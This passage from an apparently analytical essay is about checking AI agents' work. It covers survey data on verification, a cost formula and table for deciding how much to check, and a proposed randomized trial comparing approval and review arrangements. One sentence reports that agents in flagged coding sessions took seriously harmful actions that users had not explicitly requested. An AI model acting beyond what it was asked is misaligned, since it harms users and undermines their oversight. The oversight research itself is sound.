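In everyday use, many answers get no visible check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) covers 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. People questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to. These findings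 can both be true, because "some of the time" may mean rarely and the records do not show checks made outside the chat.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, though some links may be missing from the saved records. Readers cannot check a source they cannot find, so a link to a particular cell is more useful than the words "according to the workbook".

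### When checking costs more than it saves

Delegation saves time only if the whole process, including mistakes, costs less than doing the work by hand. Let T be the time the task takes a person, A the time to ask the agent and C the time to check its work. Let p be the chance that the agent makes a serious error, h the share of such errors that the check catches and R the time to repair one. L is the cost of an error that nobody catches, expressed in minutes of work, and q is the chance of such an error when a person does the task. Delegation pays when

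A + C + phR + p(1 − h)L < T + qL.

Suppose the bookkeeper needs 60 minutes to enter the invoices by hand and has a 5% chance of making a serious error. Asking the agent takes 5 minutes, the agent has a 20% chance of making a serious error, and repairing an error takes 20 minutes. The table gives the expected total in minutes for three values of L. The shares of errors caught are assumptions, although 60% matches Panko's average.

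| Checking time | Errors caught | L = 30 minutes | L = 5 hours | L = 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11 | 65 | 605 |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 20 | 41 | 257 |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 29 | 40 | 148 |
| 40 minutes | 90% | 49 | 55 | 109 |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 69 | 72 | 99 |
| Task done by hand | n/a | 62 | 75 | 210 |

If a missed error wastes half an hour, the office does best not to check. Delegating stops saving time once checking takes about 52 minutes, assuming that it catches 95% of errors. If a missed error wastes five hours, 10 to 20 minutes of checking is about right, and delegating stops saving time at about 63 minutes. If it wastes 50 hours, delegating with a ten-minute check is worse than doing the work by hand, but an hour of checking is worthwhile.

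A better check can save more time than a longer one. If control totals and a comparison of invoice numbers caught 80% of the errors in 5 minutes, the expected time lost in the five-hour case would fall from 40 minutes to 25. Gordon and colleagues propose a similar test for co-audit tools, which should save users at least as much time each week as they take to use.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. An office choosing between agents should therefore measure review time as well as error rate.

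### A field trial of review

The studies of PISTA, plan previews and agent logs used sessions of about an hour, which is too short to show how people check an agent's work after it has been mostly correct for months. Among real coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Users chose their own settings, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

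A stronger trial would randomly assign an office's real tasks to step-by-step approval, review of the finished work, or automatic checks with people handling the exceptions. Staff would also inspect a random sample of the work that passed the automatic checks, to find errors a program cannot recognise. The trial would run for several months and record all the time spent asking, approving, checking and repairing. Auditors who did not know how each task had been reviewed would then compare the results with the original records, search separately for omissions and estimate the cost of the remaining errors.

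The researchers could also plant known errors to measure how many the staff caught, then remove the rest before anyone used the work. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, a 2010 study of 97 natural errors in 44 spreadsheets, cautions that choosing realistic errors is extremely difficult. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the agent's own, the staff would look more reliable than they were.

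The best arrangement would be the one with the lowest combined cost of staff time and remaining errors, and it might differ between invoices and financial models. Within each arrangement, the researchers could vary the time allowed for checking. Review would be sufficient once ten more minutes of checking would cost more than the losses it prevented. If one arrangement left serious errors in 8% of tasks and another in 4%, the trial would need about 550 tasks per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.
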